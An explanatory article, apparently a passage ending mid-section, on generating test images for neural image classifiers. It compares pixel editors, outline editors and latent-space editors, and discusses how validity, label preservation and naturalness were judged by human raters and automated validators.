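# Testing image classifiers by editing images in a generative model's latent space: validity, correct labels and naturalness

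## What makes a generated test usable

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit labelled examples. The code contains no rules for telling a 4 from a 9, so testers can't find mistakes by reading it. They have to run the network on images and check the labels it returns.

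A test generator is a program that makes new images for testing a classifier. It starts from a seed, an image whose label the testers know, and alters it until the classifier returns a different label. The first generators mostly altered pixels. A newer kind alters a latent code, the list of numbers that a generative model (a network trained to produce images) turns into an image. One change to the code can alter the slant of a digit or the colour of a house number. It can also turn the image into a picture of something else, in which case the classifier's new label may well be correct. Most of the evidence on the method concerns images, mainly handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of everyday objects.

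### Why a fixed test set is not enough

The usual way to judge a classifier is to measure its accuracy on labelled data held back from training. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that this measures accuracy only on data from exactly the same source as the training data.

Classifiers can lose accuracy even on a new test set that closely replicates the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model they tried fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The models kept almost the same order, which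 is evidence against the idea that researchers had tuned them to the old test images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. A test set can apparently rank classifiers well and still overstate their accuracy on new images.

The drop is larger when the content is new. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to name broad categories, then tested them on subtypes left out of training, as if a network that had learned "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars had to classify a ship. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on most of their data sets, and by 7 to 13 on a collection of species photographs that covers its categories more densely. In both studies, the researchers needed new labelled images to detect the problem. Collecting such images is slow and expensive, which is the reason to generate them instead.

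### An answer for every image

Conventional programs check their input. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a function that computes the square root of a positive number, which should raise an error when it receives a negative one. By contrast, the paper notes, a classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal even for a picture of a car. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) also observes that the image only has to have the right format, such as the right size.

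*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) compares a program with a neural network. The program has separate branches for acceptable input and errors, while the network has a single path and usually no output that means "error". The network therefore processes any input in much the same way. Dola and colleagues tested a 52-neuron digit classifier on 100 generated images that resembled the training data and 100 that did not, and the number of neurons activated differed by one between the two sets.

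The arithmetic of the last layer has the same effect. The network computes a raw score *z* for each class, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into shares:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier gives each class a share between 0 and 1, with all the shares adding up to 1, and returns the class with the largest share. A classifier with ten digit classes therefore returns a digit even for a photograph of a car, and that digit's share is at least 0.1.

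These softmax scores can overstate the probability that the answer is right. Su and colleagues found that one network's accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on familiar kinds of object to 60.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while its average top score fell only from 93.4 to 82.3. When they instead blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images until a network lost the same amount of accuracy, the scores fell further, by an average of 17.3 points compared with 9.9 for unfamiliar objects. Confidence seems to respond more to visible damage than to unfamiliar content, which matters for generated tests because a good generator leaves no visible damage.

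The scores also define the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier rates two classes as equally likely. In an example from Duan and colleagues, typical 8s have a score close to 1 for the digit 8, but somewhere between the 8s and the 9s the scores for both digits are near 0.5. Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, describe a similar case, a 5 that also gets a high score as a 6. Many generators search near the boundary because a small edit there can change the predicted class.

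This boundary is the classifier's. Human readers also have one, somewhere between a clear 9 and a clear 4, where they change their minds about the digit. The two boundaries may not coincide, and the images worth finding lie between them, where people and the classifier assign different labels. A generator that uses only the classifier's scores can detect when an image crosses the classifier's boundary, but not when it crosses the human one.

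### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a test has passed. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the oracle problem as occurring when a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible to verify. This problem is inherent in testing classifiers. Dunn and colleagues remark that if testers had a program that could label every image correctly, they would have had no reason to train a network. People can label images, but their labels cost money, and a generator can produce images faster than people can look at them.

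Nobody has labelled the edited image, so test generators reuse the label of the seed, which is the image before editing. Let *x* be the seed, *x′* the edited image, *f* the classifier and *O* the label that a careful person would give. The classifier is wrong about *x′* if f(x′) ≠ O(x′), but the generator checks whether f(x′) ≠ O(x) instead. The two conditions are equivalent if O(x′) = O(x), and generators are built on the assumption that this holds as long as the edit is small.

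How small an edit must be to preserve an image's label is a matter of judgement. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges that human perception should decide whether two images are close enough, but that in practice an approximation is used instead. Assuming that a small change preserves the label is fairly safe when a generator edits pixels, because it can make changes that people barely notice. The assumption is much less safe for latent codes because, as *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) notes, a small change to the code can produce a large change in the image.

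One way to test without knowing an image's correct label is to run two classifiers and keep the images on which they disagree. If such an image has a single true label, at least one classifier is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. If the image is meaningless, it has no correct label, so the disagreement doesn't show an error. Another way is to treat a changed answer as a sign that the classifier's decision is unstable near the seed, rather than as a definite error, as Duan and colleagues do. This is reasonable as long as the edit preserves the image's meaning, but if the edit turns one digit into another, the classifier should change its answer.

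Suppose the seed image is a handwritten 9 that the classifier labels correctly. The generator edits the seed's latent code until the classifier returns 4. Because 4 differs from the seed's label, this is an apparent failure until someone looks at the edited image.

- The loop of the 9 is flatter than before but still closed, and anyone would read a 9. The classifier is wrong, and this is a true failure.
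- The loop has opened at the top and the strokes now form a 4. The classifier is right. The mistake is in the label that the test carried over from the seed.
- The strokes have broken up into blobs that are no digit at all. The image is invalid, and no answer from the list would have been correct.

Maryam and colleagues show a real example of each kind, three misclassified images that all had 9 as their expected label. The classifier's output doesn't distinguish the kinds, because it could give 0.55 to the 4 and 0.40 to the 9 for all three images.

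Reusing the seed's label for the edited image can hide real mistakes as well as produce false failures. Suppose an edit turns a 9 into a clear 4. If the classifier still returns 9, it is wrong, but its answer matches the seed's label, so the generator doesn't report a failure. If the classifier returns 7, the generator correctly reports a failure but lists the expected answer as 9 instead of 4.

### Valid, label-preserving, natural

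The 9 that became a 4 and the 9 that became blobs are bad tests for different reasons, and the field has separate terms for them. A generated image is *valid* if people can recognise it as one of the classes in the classifier's task. Riccio and Tonella require that a person who knows the domain can "confidently assign a label" to the image from the task's classes, so a sharp photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals. An image is *label-preserving* if people still see the seed's class in it. It is *natural* if it resembles, by some stated measure, the data that the classifier is meant to handle. The measure has to be stated because different measures can give different results for the same image.

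An image that preserves its label must also be valid, because anything that still shows a 9 shows a digit. Riccio and Tonella therefore count preserved labels only among the valid images. None of the other implications between validity, label preservation and realism holds. To show that a valid image can be unrealistic, they give the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people may still recognise as an animal. In their experiments, pairs of crowd workers judged the output of several generators, and the results include cases where each of these other implications fails.

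Some generated images were valid but unlike the original data. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has only black backgrounds, but some generated digits had grey ones. People read these easily. Riccio and Tonella also ran two automated validators, programs that accept or reject an image based on how well a network trained on the original data can reconstruct it. The validators rejected most of the grey-background digits that people had accepted. People and validators disagreed even more about house numbers that a generator had redrawn in plain black and white. The crowd workers agreed that 46 of these images showed house numbers, but both validators rejected all 46.

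The opposite mismatch occurred with photographs. One generator produced patchworks of plausible texture that depicted nothing, yet both validators accepted all 20 of its images. The crowd workers reached agreement on only ten, and judged four of those invalid. This was partly the fault of the measure, which responded to small-scale features such as texture and did not detect that the image as a whole made no sense.

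The third mismatch is an image that looks natural but no longer matches its seed's label, such as the perfect 4 made from a 9. In Riccio and Tonella's house-number tests, every seed was a 5, but one of the resulting images looks to people like a convincing 1. Only 9 per cent of the valid house numbers from the generator that made it kept the seed's label. This kind of bad test is the hardest to catch because nothing in the image looks wrong, so a naturalness filter is likely to accept it.

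Not all researchers use "validity" and "naturalness" in this way. Dola and colleagues call an input valid when it fits the distribution of the training data, which is a kind of naturalness. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, ask people separately whether the image kept its label, how realistic it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether they are unsure. But they also call cartoon-like images with a recognisable object "arguably not valid" as tests, although Riccio and Tonella's definition would admit them. Whether such images should count surely depends on the classifier's job. A cartoon pizza is a fair test for a classifier that sorts whatever users upload, but it is irrelevant to one that classifies images from a canteen camera. Treating validity and naturalness separately lets the tester decide whether to include such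 images.

All of these definitions depend on a person being able to look at a digit or a pizza and say what it is. For data that people cannot read at a glance, such as raw sensor signals, it is much less clear who would decide whether an edited input is valid.

### Latent codes

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each. That allows 256^784 different images, a number with 1,889 digits. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data concentrate near surfaces, called manifolds, that have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. For example, one of the data sets that Koulakis and Seibold (2026) work with in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*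 includes pictures of a heart that can move sideways, move up and down, turn and change size. Each picture has 4,096 pixel values, but four numbers determine all of them.

Nobody knows how many numbers it takes to describe real photographs or handwriting. Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to images of the digit 1; seven gave between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9 from a newer method, and argues that the type of method Pope and colleagues used gives severe underestimates. These estimates differ widely, but even 152 is less than a fifth of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST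 image.

A latent code describes an image as a vector of numbers, which a generative model turns into the image. The model's latent space is the set of all its possible codes. The model learns this coding during training, without anyone assigning a meaning to each number in advance. Similar codes tend to give similar images, and moving through the space can change slant, thickness, pose or colour. One widely used model of ImageNet photographs uses codes of 128 numbers, though some kinds of generative model need far longer ones.

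An encoder *E* turns an image into a code, and a decoder *D* turns a code into an image. The test generator computes z = E(x) for the seed, adds a change δ, and gives the classifier the picture D(z + δ). Even when δ is zero, the decoded picture may differ slightly from the original seed. Maryam and colleagues therefore run the classifier on the unedited picture first and drop the seed if the answer is already wrong. When a generative model has no encoder, the test generator picks a random code and requests a class. The seed's label then depends on the assumption that the model produced an image of that class.

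A decoder trained on digits mostly produces images that look like digits, which helps keep edited images natural. An edit can still change the correct label, for example by turning a 9 into a 4, because the decoder has learned to produce both. It can also make the image invalid. The decoder produces an image for every code, just as the classifier produces a label for every image, and a code between those of a 9 and those of a 4 may give an image that is neither. Riccio and Tonella attribute the invalid images from generative models to this sort of gap, a lack of continuity in the latent space.

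## Editing pixels compared with editing latent codes

A pixel editor changes the image directly, computing x′ = x + δ, where δ holds one number for each pixel value. A latent editor changes the code and then decodes it, so x′ = D(z + δ). A third kind of generator converts the image into a description that people designed, such as the outline of a digit, and edits that description. When people later judged the images, pixel editors were better than latent editors at keeping the correct label on digits, even though the early complaints about invalid tests concerned pixel editors.

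### How pixel editors work

An early pixel editor, which *DeepXplore* (2017) describes, needs several classifiers trained for the same task. It takes a seed to which they all give the same class, *c*, and picks one of the classifiers at random. Then it changes the image to increase this sum:

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_j is the chosen classifier, F_k(x)[c] is the score that classifier *k* gives to class *c*, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the tester sets. Increasing the sum lowers the chosen classifier's score for *c* while the others keep theirs. The last term, f_n, is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. DeepXplore calculates the gradient of the sum, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the sum, and moves the image one step in the gradient's direction. It repeats this until the classifiers disagree.

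An unrestricted gradient would change every pixel by a different amount. DeepXplore therefore modifies the gradient before each step to imitate something that could happen to a camera. The "light" rule adds the same amount to all pixels, which brightens or darkens the whole image. "Occlusion" confines the change to one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens. "Blackout" changes several tiny squares and can only darken them, as specks of dirt on the lens would.

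The term f_n is meant to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold in at least one test. Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage in ordinary software testing, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Researchers hoped that tests activating more neurons would reveal more mistakes.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one classifier rather than several. It lowers the score of the classifier's current answer, raises the scores of the four classes ranked just below it, and tries to activate ten selected neurons. It adds the resulting gradient to the whole image as faint noise. If the new image raises coverage and is less than 0.02 from the original by a standard pixel distance, it joins a queue for further editing. The limit applies only to this queue, so a reported failure can be further away. Even so, failures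 on MNIST averaged less than 0.3 from their original images, compared with 8.3 for DeepXplore. In one example, the classifier labels a 9 as a 4 after an edit that makes no visible change. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 misclassified images and found none whose content had changed.

DeepHunter, which Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name, doesn't use gradients to edit images. It applies random transformations of eight types: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. An image can go through many edits in a row, and harmless edits can add up to a harmful one. DeepHunter therefore allows only one of the last four, the geometric ones, per image. For the other four it counts the pixels that have changed (L₀) and finds the largest change to any pixel on the scale from 0 to 255 (L∞). It accepts the image if

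L₀ < α × (number of pixels), or L∞ < β × 255

where α and β are fractions that the tester chooses. A few pixels may change by any amount, or many pixels may change a little. If the image has already had its one geometric edit, DeepHunter compares it with the version just after that edit, because otherwise shifting a digit slightly to the left would count as a huge change. Xie and colleagues assume that images within these limits keep their meaning.

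Strict distance limits rule out most bad weather. Fog, for example, changes nearly every pixel considerably, although people can still see what is in the picture. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, therefore dropped these limits from a generator based on DeepHunter and added fog, rain and motion blur. They then retrained classifiers on the generated images. Accuracy on generated images held back from the retraining rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by only 0.37 points. Pixel editing is best suited to finding faults of this type, where a classifier identifies an object correctly in a clean picture but fails when the picture is damaged.

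### Redrawing a digit's outline

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a generator that edits a hand-built description of an image. DeepJanus uses a tracing program to turn a 28-by-28 digit into a smooth outline made of Bézier curves, each with a start point, an end point and two control points that bend it. It then moves one randomly chosen point and converts the outline back into pixels. The strokes stay smooth, so the result looks like handwriting, whereas DLFuzz's images look like noisy copies of the seed.

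DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar images, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. It gives priority to pairs that differ from those it has already found, so that the tests spread out along the decision boundary. Riccio and Tonella ran it on two digit classifiers, a strong one with 99.1 per cent accuracy and a weak one, deliberately trained badly, with 84.3 per cent. They then had crowd workers read 90 misclassified images from each classifier, with one worker per image. The workers saw the seed's digit in 82 of the weak classifier's 90 images, but in only 69 of the strong classifier's. They were also less sure of their answers for the strong classifier.

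The strong classifier tolerated larger changes, and by the time it failed, more of the images had changed enough that people would also label them differently. So when a generator keeps editing until the answer changes, the classifier may be right in some of its apparent failures, and the share of such cases grows as classifiers improve.

The same method works for roads in a driving simulator, where DeepJanus moves points on the centre line. Riccio and Tonella could replace human judgement with a written rule, the minimum curve radius in American highway guidelines. Of the roads on which a well-trained driving system left its lane, only 1 in 142 met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained system. A hand-built description can therefore make it possible to check validity with a written rule. But somebody has to build the description, and no outline format covers dogs, pizzas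 and the other ImageNet classes.

### What each kind of edit can reach

Suppose the seed is a handwritten 9. A pixel editor can produce the same 9 with noise, a covered corner or different brightness. DeepJanus can produce 9s of other shapes, but only as white strokes on black, because its outlines can't represent anything else. A latent editor can change the whole shape of the 9 at once, and in images of house numbers it can also change the background. Testers can use it to check whether the classifier generalises to 9s that nobody in the data set wrote. However, it can also turn the 9 into a 4 or a 7, which makes the original label wrong.

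According to *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), generative models represent the features of an image and easily filter out changes to single pixels. A classifier that fails on faint noise could therefore pass every latent test. Passing DLFuzz's pixel-based tests, in turn, is little evidence that a classifier can handle unfamiliar handwriting.

In their 2022 study of invalid test inputs, Riccio and Tonella consider pixel editing more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because cameras rarely produce the same kinds of corruption unless they malfunction. That seems right for the noise DLFuzz calculates, but less so for glare, fog or a dirty lens. Riccio and Tonella also suggest combining the methods. A latent editor would make new images, a validator would remove those unlike the training data, and a pixel editor would use the rest as seeds,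 which someone would still have to label.

### Early evidence against pixel editing

Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic, on four classifiers of handwritten digits and four of house numbers. Their validator rejected 42 per cent of the tests on average, but the rate varied widely with the type of edit. For handwritten digits, it rejected over 90 per cent of DeepXplore's occlusion images but under 1 per cent of its blackout images, presumably because darkening a black background changes nothing. It rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests.

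The rejected images also distorted neuron coverage. In one case, 100 accepted images from DeepXplore activated 69.2 per cent of a small network's neurons, and adding 100 rejected ones raised this to 80.8 per cent. A tester using coverage to decide when to stop would have counted the increase as progress. Across all classifiers, generators and four coverage measures, the rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72 per cent of comparisons.

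No people judged these images, and the number rejected depended on the validator. The first validator rejected between 36 and 46 per cent of DLFuzz's handwritten digits for three of the classifiers, and under 1 per cent for the fourth. A second validator, built on a different generative model, rejected all of them. The finding about coverage is more reliable than the 42 per cent figure because it requires only that some tests be clearly unlike the data.

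Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests. They took two standard methods for making small, misleading changes to pixels, added a term that spreads activity over more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. They estimated naturalness with two automatic measures. Only 1 of 64 results showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images, while in 44, higher coverage went with less natural images. Coverage had a strong positive link with the misclassification rate in 2 of 64 results and a negative link in 33. These are correlations, and Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against maximising coverage for its own sake but don't claim that it is useless.

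Generators still use coverage as a guide, though not always neuron coverage. Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage measures and found only modest differences in how much retraining helped. The fastest, which summarises the network's internal representation of an image without tracking individual neurons, needed about two hours per run, while neuron coverage took almost nine times as long.

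### Five generators judged by people

In 2022, Riccio and Tonella gave pixel editors, latent editors and DeepJanus the same task and had people judge the results. The pixel editors were DeepXplore and DLFuzz. The latent editors were Sinvad, which adds random numbers to single entries of a latent code, and Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues. Strictly speaking, Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generative model's first layers instead of the code itself.

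Riccio and Tonella ran all five generators on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers, and all except DeepJanus on ImageNet. For each data set, they used the same trained classifier with every generator, copying it between software frameworks where necessary. To limit computation, they used a single seed class per data set, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and "pizza" for ImageNet. They let each generator run until it had produced 100 misclassified images for each digit data set and 20 for ImageNet.

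Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 raters through a crowdsourcing service, and two raters looked at each image. For digits, raters chose one of the ten classes or said that the image showed no digit. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the class predicted by the classifier, some other real object, and no real object. Each survey included one obvious image to catch inattentive raters. Riccio and Tonella dropped images on which the two raters disagreed about validity. The two automated validators also judged every image.

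| Data set | Generator | What it edits | Accepted by each validator (%) | Valid for raters (%) | Valid images that kept the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | pixels | 35, 35 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | pixels | 37, 85 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | latent code | 97, 100 | 100 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | first layers | 90, 100 | 99 | 54 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | outline | 97, 100 | 100 | 93 |
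| SVHN | DeepXplore | pixels | 51, 99 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | pixels | 100, 100 | 96 | 50 |
| SVHN | Sinvad | latent code | 100, 100 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | first layers | 99, 100 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | outline | 0, 1 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | pixels | 100, 100 | 90 | 94 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | pixels | 100, 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | latent code | 100, 100 | 60 | 83 |
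| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | first layers | 100, 100 | 100 | 100 |

On MNIST, the validators accepted 35 to 85 per cent of the pixel edits and 90 to 100 per cent of the latent edits, so a tester who relied on validators would choose a latent editor. Yet among the valid edits (those still readable as digits), 92 to 99 per cent of the pixel edits kept their label of 5, compared with only 54 to 58 per cent of the latent edits.

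The figure of 85 per cent is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same paper that validator accepts all 99 of the DLFuzz digits on which the raters agreed. If that is correct, the validators' acceptance rates for latent and pixel edits differ less than the table suggests. The other validator, from Dola and colleagues' work, still accepted only 37 per cent of DLFuzz's images, although the raters found all 99 of the digits they agreed on valid. Much of the earlier evidence against pixel editing therefore probably concerned images that look unlike MNIST but that people can read.

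On MNIST, raters rejected more than a few images from only one tool, DeepXplore. Its light rule had turned some digits almost completely white or black. DLFuzz's noise was fainter and didn't do this, and its images had the highest or joint-highest validity on all three data sets.

The raters agreed on 74 of Sinvad's 100 SVHN images. They called 67 of those (90 per cent) valid, but only about six of the valid images (9 per cent) still showed a 5, the original label. A tester who checked all 100 apparent failures would therefore have confirmed roughly six true ones, compared with about 41 for DeepXplore and 35 for DLFuzz.

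Raters may have misread some SVHN images that editing had hardly changed, because the photographs are small and blurred and sometimes include neighbouring digits. DLFuzz's noise is faint, yet only half of its valid house numbers kept their label. The surveys included no unedited house numbers, which would have shown how often raters misread them. Frequent misreading would make all the SVHN figures too low, but it would affect every generator, and Sinvad still did far worse than either pixel editor.

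DeepJanus preserved 93 per cent of labels on MNIST but only 9 per cent on SVHN. It represents images as outlines, which suits handwriting but reduces colour photographs to black and white shapes. An input model that works well for one set of digit images can therefore fail on another.

### Why small pixel changes keep the label

When a classifier chooses between 9 and 4, the difference between its two scores is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values near the seed, with weights w_i. If a pixel editor changes every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the difference changes by ε × Σ|w_i|. In an MNIST image, 784 small changes all move the difference in the same direction. People see faint grain because the changes don't form a stroke. The classifier's boundary can therefore be very close to the seed in directions where the human boundary is far away.

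A decoder trained on digits can hardly produce the grainy noise that pixel edits can add. It can change slant, thickness and whether a loop is closed, which are features people also use to tell digits apart. If a classifier is accurate on ordinary handwriting, its decision boundary along these features should be close to where people would draw it. A latent edit that changes the classifier's answer has therefore often changed the digit people see, or made it ambiguous.

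The way generators select images makes this worse. Suppose a latent editor makes 1,000 edits of a 5, of which 950 still show a 5 and 50 show another digit, and the classifier is right 98 per cent of the time on both groups. It mislabels 19 of the 950 5s and correctly labels 49 of the 50 changed digits. The generator reports all 68 as failures because the classifier did not label them 5, but 49 of them, or 72 per cent, are correct answers. This proportion rises as classifiers become more accurate, which fits DeepJanus's result with its strong and weak classifiers.

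Changing a digit's shape doesn't have to change its label. DeepJanus kept 93 per cent of labels on MNIST, probably in part because it moves one point of the outline at a time and looks for failures close to images that the classifier still gets right. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does poorly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the values inside the generative model within the range seen in training. This would explain why Feature Perturbations did much better on SVHN and ImageNet, but not why it kept slightly fewer labels than Sinvad on MNIST. Staying within that range may keep an image readable, but an edit can still turn it into a clear image of a different digit.

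ImageNet is the exception to the pattern. Every image from Feature Perturbations was valid and still showed a pizza, a better result than either pixel editor achieved. This may be because the ImageNet classifier makes more mistakes than the digit classifiers, so a modest change to a pizza image is enough to cause an error. Another possible reason is that the pizza class has fewer close neighbours than the digit 5.

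The samples are also small. Each generator produced 20 ImageNet images, all from one class. Even if one edit in ten destroyed the label, all 20 images in a set would keep their labels about one time in eight. Sinvad's 83 per cent is based on only six valid images, five of which kept the label. These results show that latent edits can preserve a photograph's label, but not how often they would do so for ImageNet's other 999 classes.

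### A comparison without raters

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepHunter and Sinvad with two other tools, DeepFault and AdvGAN, on larger samples. DeepFault looks for neurons associated with wrong answers and changes pixels to activate them. AdvGAN trains a network to produce a disturbance, which it adds to the image. Mzoughi and colleagues group AdvGAN with Sinvad as a generative approach, but AdvGAN still edits the seed's pixels. Sinvad is the only one of the four that edits latent codes.

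For each data set, the comparison used ten groups of 100 seed images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of seeds for which a tool found at least one misclassified image, followed by the LPIPS value in brackets. LPIPS is an automatic measure of how different two images look, and a low value means that the edited image still looks like its seed.

| Generator | What it edits | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
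|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | pixels | 71% (0.45) | 72% (0.23) | 34% (0.22) |
| DeepFault | pixels | 1% (0.17) | 90% (0.61) | 43% (0.44) |
| AdvGAN | pixels | 99% (0.12) | 84% (0.29) | 32% (0.30) |
| Sinvad | latent code | 89% (0.29) | 52% (0.56) | 100% (0.94) |

Sinvad's perfect score on ImageNet came from invalid images, some of them completely black. The measure counts a black image as a success whenever the classifier's answer differs from the seed's label. Nobody checked the labels on the other data sets either. If Sinvad turned many MNIST digits into different ones, as it did in the 2022 study, its 89 per cent score includes many images that the classifier labelled correctly.

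Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that generative approaches tend to make more natural changes on simple data sets. Their results support this for AdvGAN but hardly for Sinvad, whose digits were further from their seeds than DeepFault's. LPIPS is also an imperfect measure of naturalness here because it compares each image with its seed, and a flawless 4 can be far from the 9 it was made from.

The tools also differ greatly in speed. On ImageNet, AdvGAN took one minute per image, Sinvad nine and DeepHunter eighteen. Only about 2 per cent of the ImageNet images that DeepHunter generated were misclassified, because it chooses transformations at random.

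Sinvad's two ImageNet results differ partly because the two studies used different generative models. Riccio and Tonella ran Sinvad with BigGAN, a large model already trained on ImageNet. Mzoughi and colleagues tried to enlarge the small model that Sinvad uses for digits, but it never learned to generate photographs.

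## Choosing and training the generative model

A latent editor can only produce images that its generative model can generate, as Sinvad's two ImageNet results show. Testers have used four main kinds of model, which differ in how they turn a latent code into an image. Some can't encode a real photograph or generate an image of a requested class.

### Four ways to turn a code into an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an encoder and a decoder that train together. For each training image *x*, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every entry of the code. Training draws a code *z* at random from that range, decodes it, and adjusts both networks to reduce

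‖x − D(z)‖² + ½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²)

The first part is the reconstruction error, here the squared difference between the pixels of the original and decoded images. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. This second part makes the ranges of different images overlap, so a small step in the latent space usually gives a similar picture. Without it, the encoder could give each image its own isolated point, and the codes in between might decode to nonsense. The overlap also causes blur, because when one code could stand for several images, the decoder reduces its error by outputting something close to their average.

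A generative adversarial network (GAN) normally has no encoder. Its generator *G* turns a random code into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *d* that an image is real. The two networks train against each other on one quantity:

E[ln d(x)] + E[ln(1 − d(G(z)))]

Here E stands for the average, over real images *x* in the first term and random codes *z* in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum and the generator to reduce it. The discriminator can easily distinguish a blurred picture from a photograph, so GANs often give sharper images than VAEs. However, GANs are harder to train. Maryam and colleagues mention instability and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of image in the data. A tester searching a model with mode collapse would miss the other kinds without noticing.

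Style-based GANs such as StyleGAN add an intermediate code. A first network converts the random code *z* into a code *w*, which then controls every layer of the generator. The early layers set the coarse structure of the image and the later ones its fine detail, and a tester can give different layers different codes. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a control called truncation, which pulls *w* towards the average code w̄:

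w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the latent code unchanged, and lower values give more typical but less varied images. At each setting, people reviewed 25 generated images that had changed the classifier's prediction. On MNIST they accepted 11 of the 25 without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 they accepted 13, 17 and 16, but with so few images these differences could be due to chance. The accepted digits also became more alike, as the average LPIPS distance between them fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

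Training a diffusion model adds random noise to an image in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo the steps. To draw a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this to a compressed code rather than to pixels, and a decoder then turns the cleaned code into an image. The test generator edits the noisy code at the start. This code is still large. In the version that Maryam and colleagues used, it has 16,384 numbers, over twenty times as many as an MNIST digit has pixels.

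A text prompt such as "a photo of a pizza" steers the cleaning, and a setting called the guidance scale, *s*, determines how strongly. In the usual method, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt (ε_p) and once without it (ε_0), and the model removes

ε_0 + s(ε_p − ε_0)

A guidance scale above 1 amplifies the prompt's effect, so the images fit the text better but vary less. Maryam and colleagues set the scale to 3.5 when generating seeds and 1.4 when editing them. They wanted variety among the seeds and adherence to the label during editing, but by their own description of the scale, these values should do the opposite. Guidance was therefore weaker during editing, when the label was most at risk. The same noise also produces a different image at a different scale, so part of the difference between a seed and its edited version may come from the change in scale rather than the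 edit.

### Training data and class conditioning

One option is to train the generative model on the same data as the classifier, as Maryam and colleagues did with their VAEs and GANs. The images then resemble data the classifier should handle, but gaps in the data limit what the model can generate. If no 7 in the training set has a crossbar, for example, the model has little basis for drawing one. A model pretrained on a huge collection of web images can draw far more, though not necessarily in the proportions the classifier will encounter.

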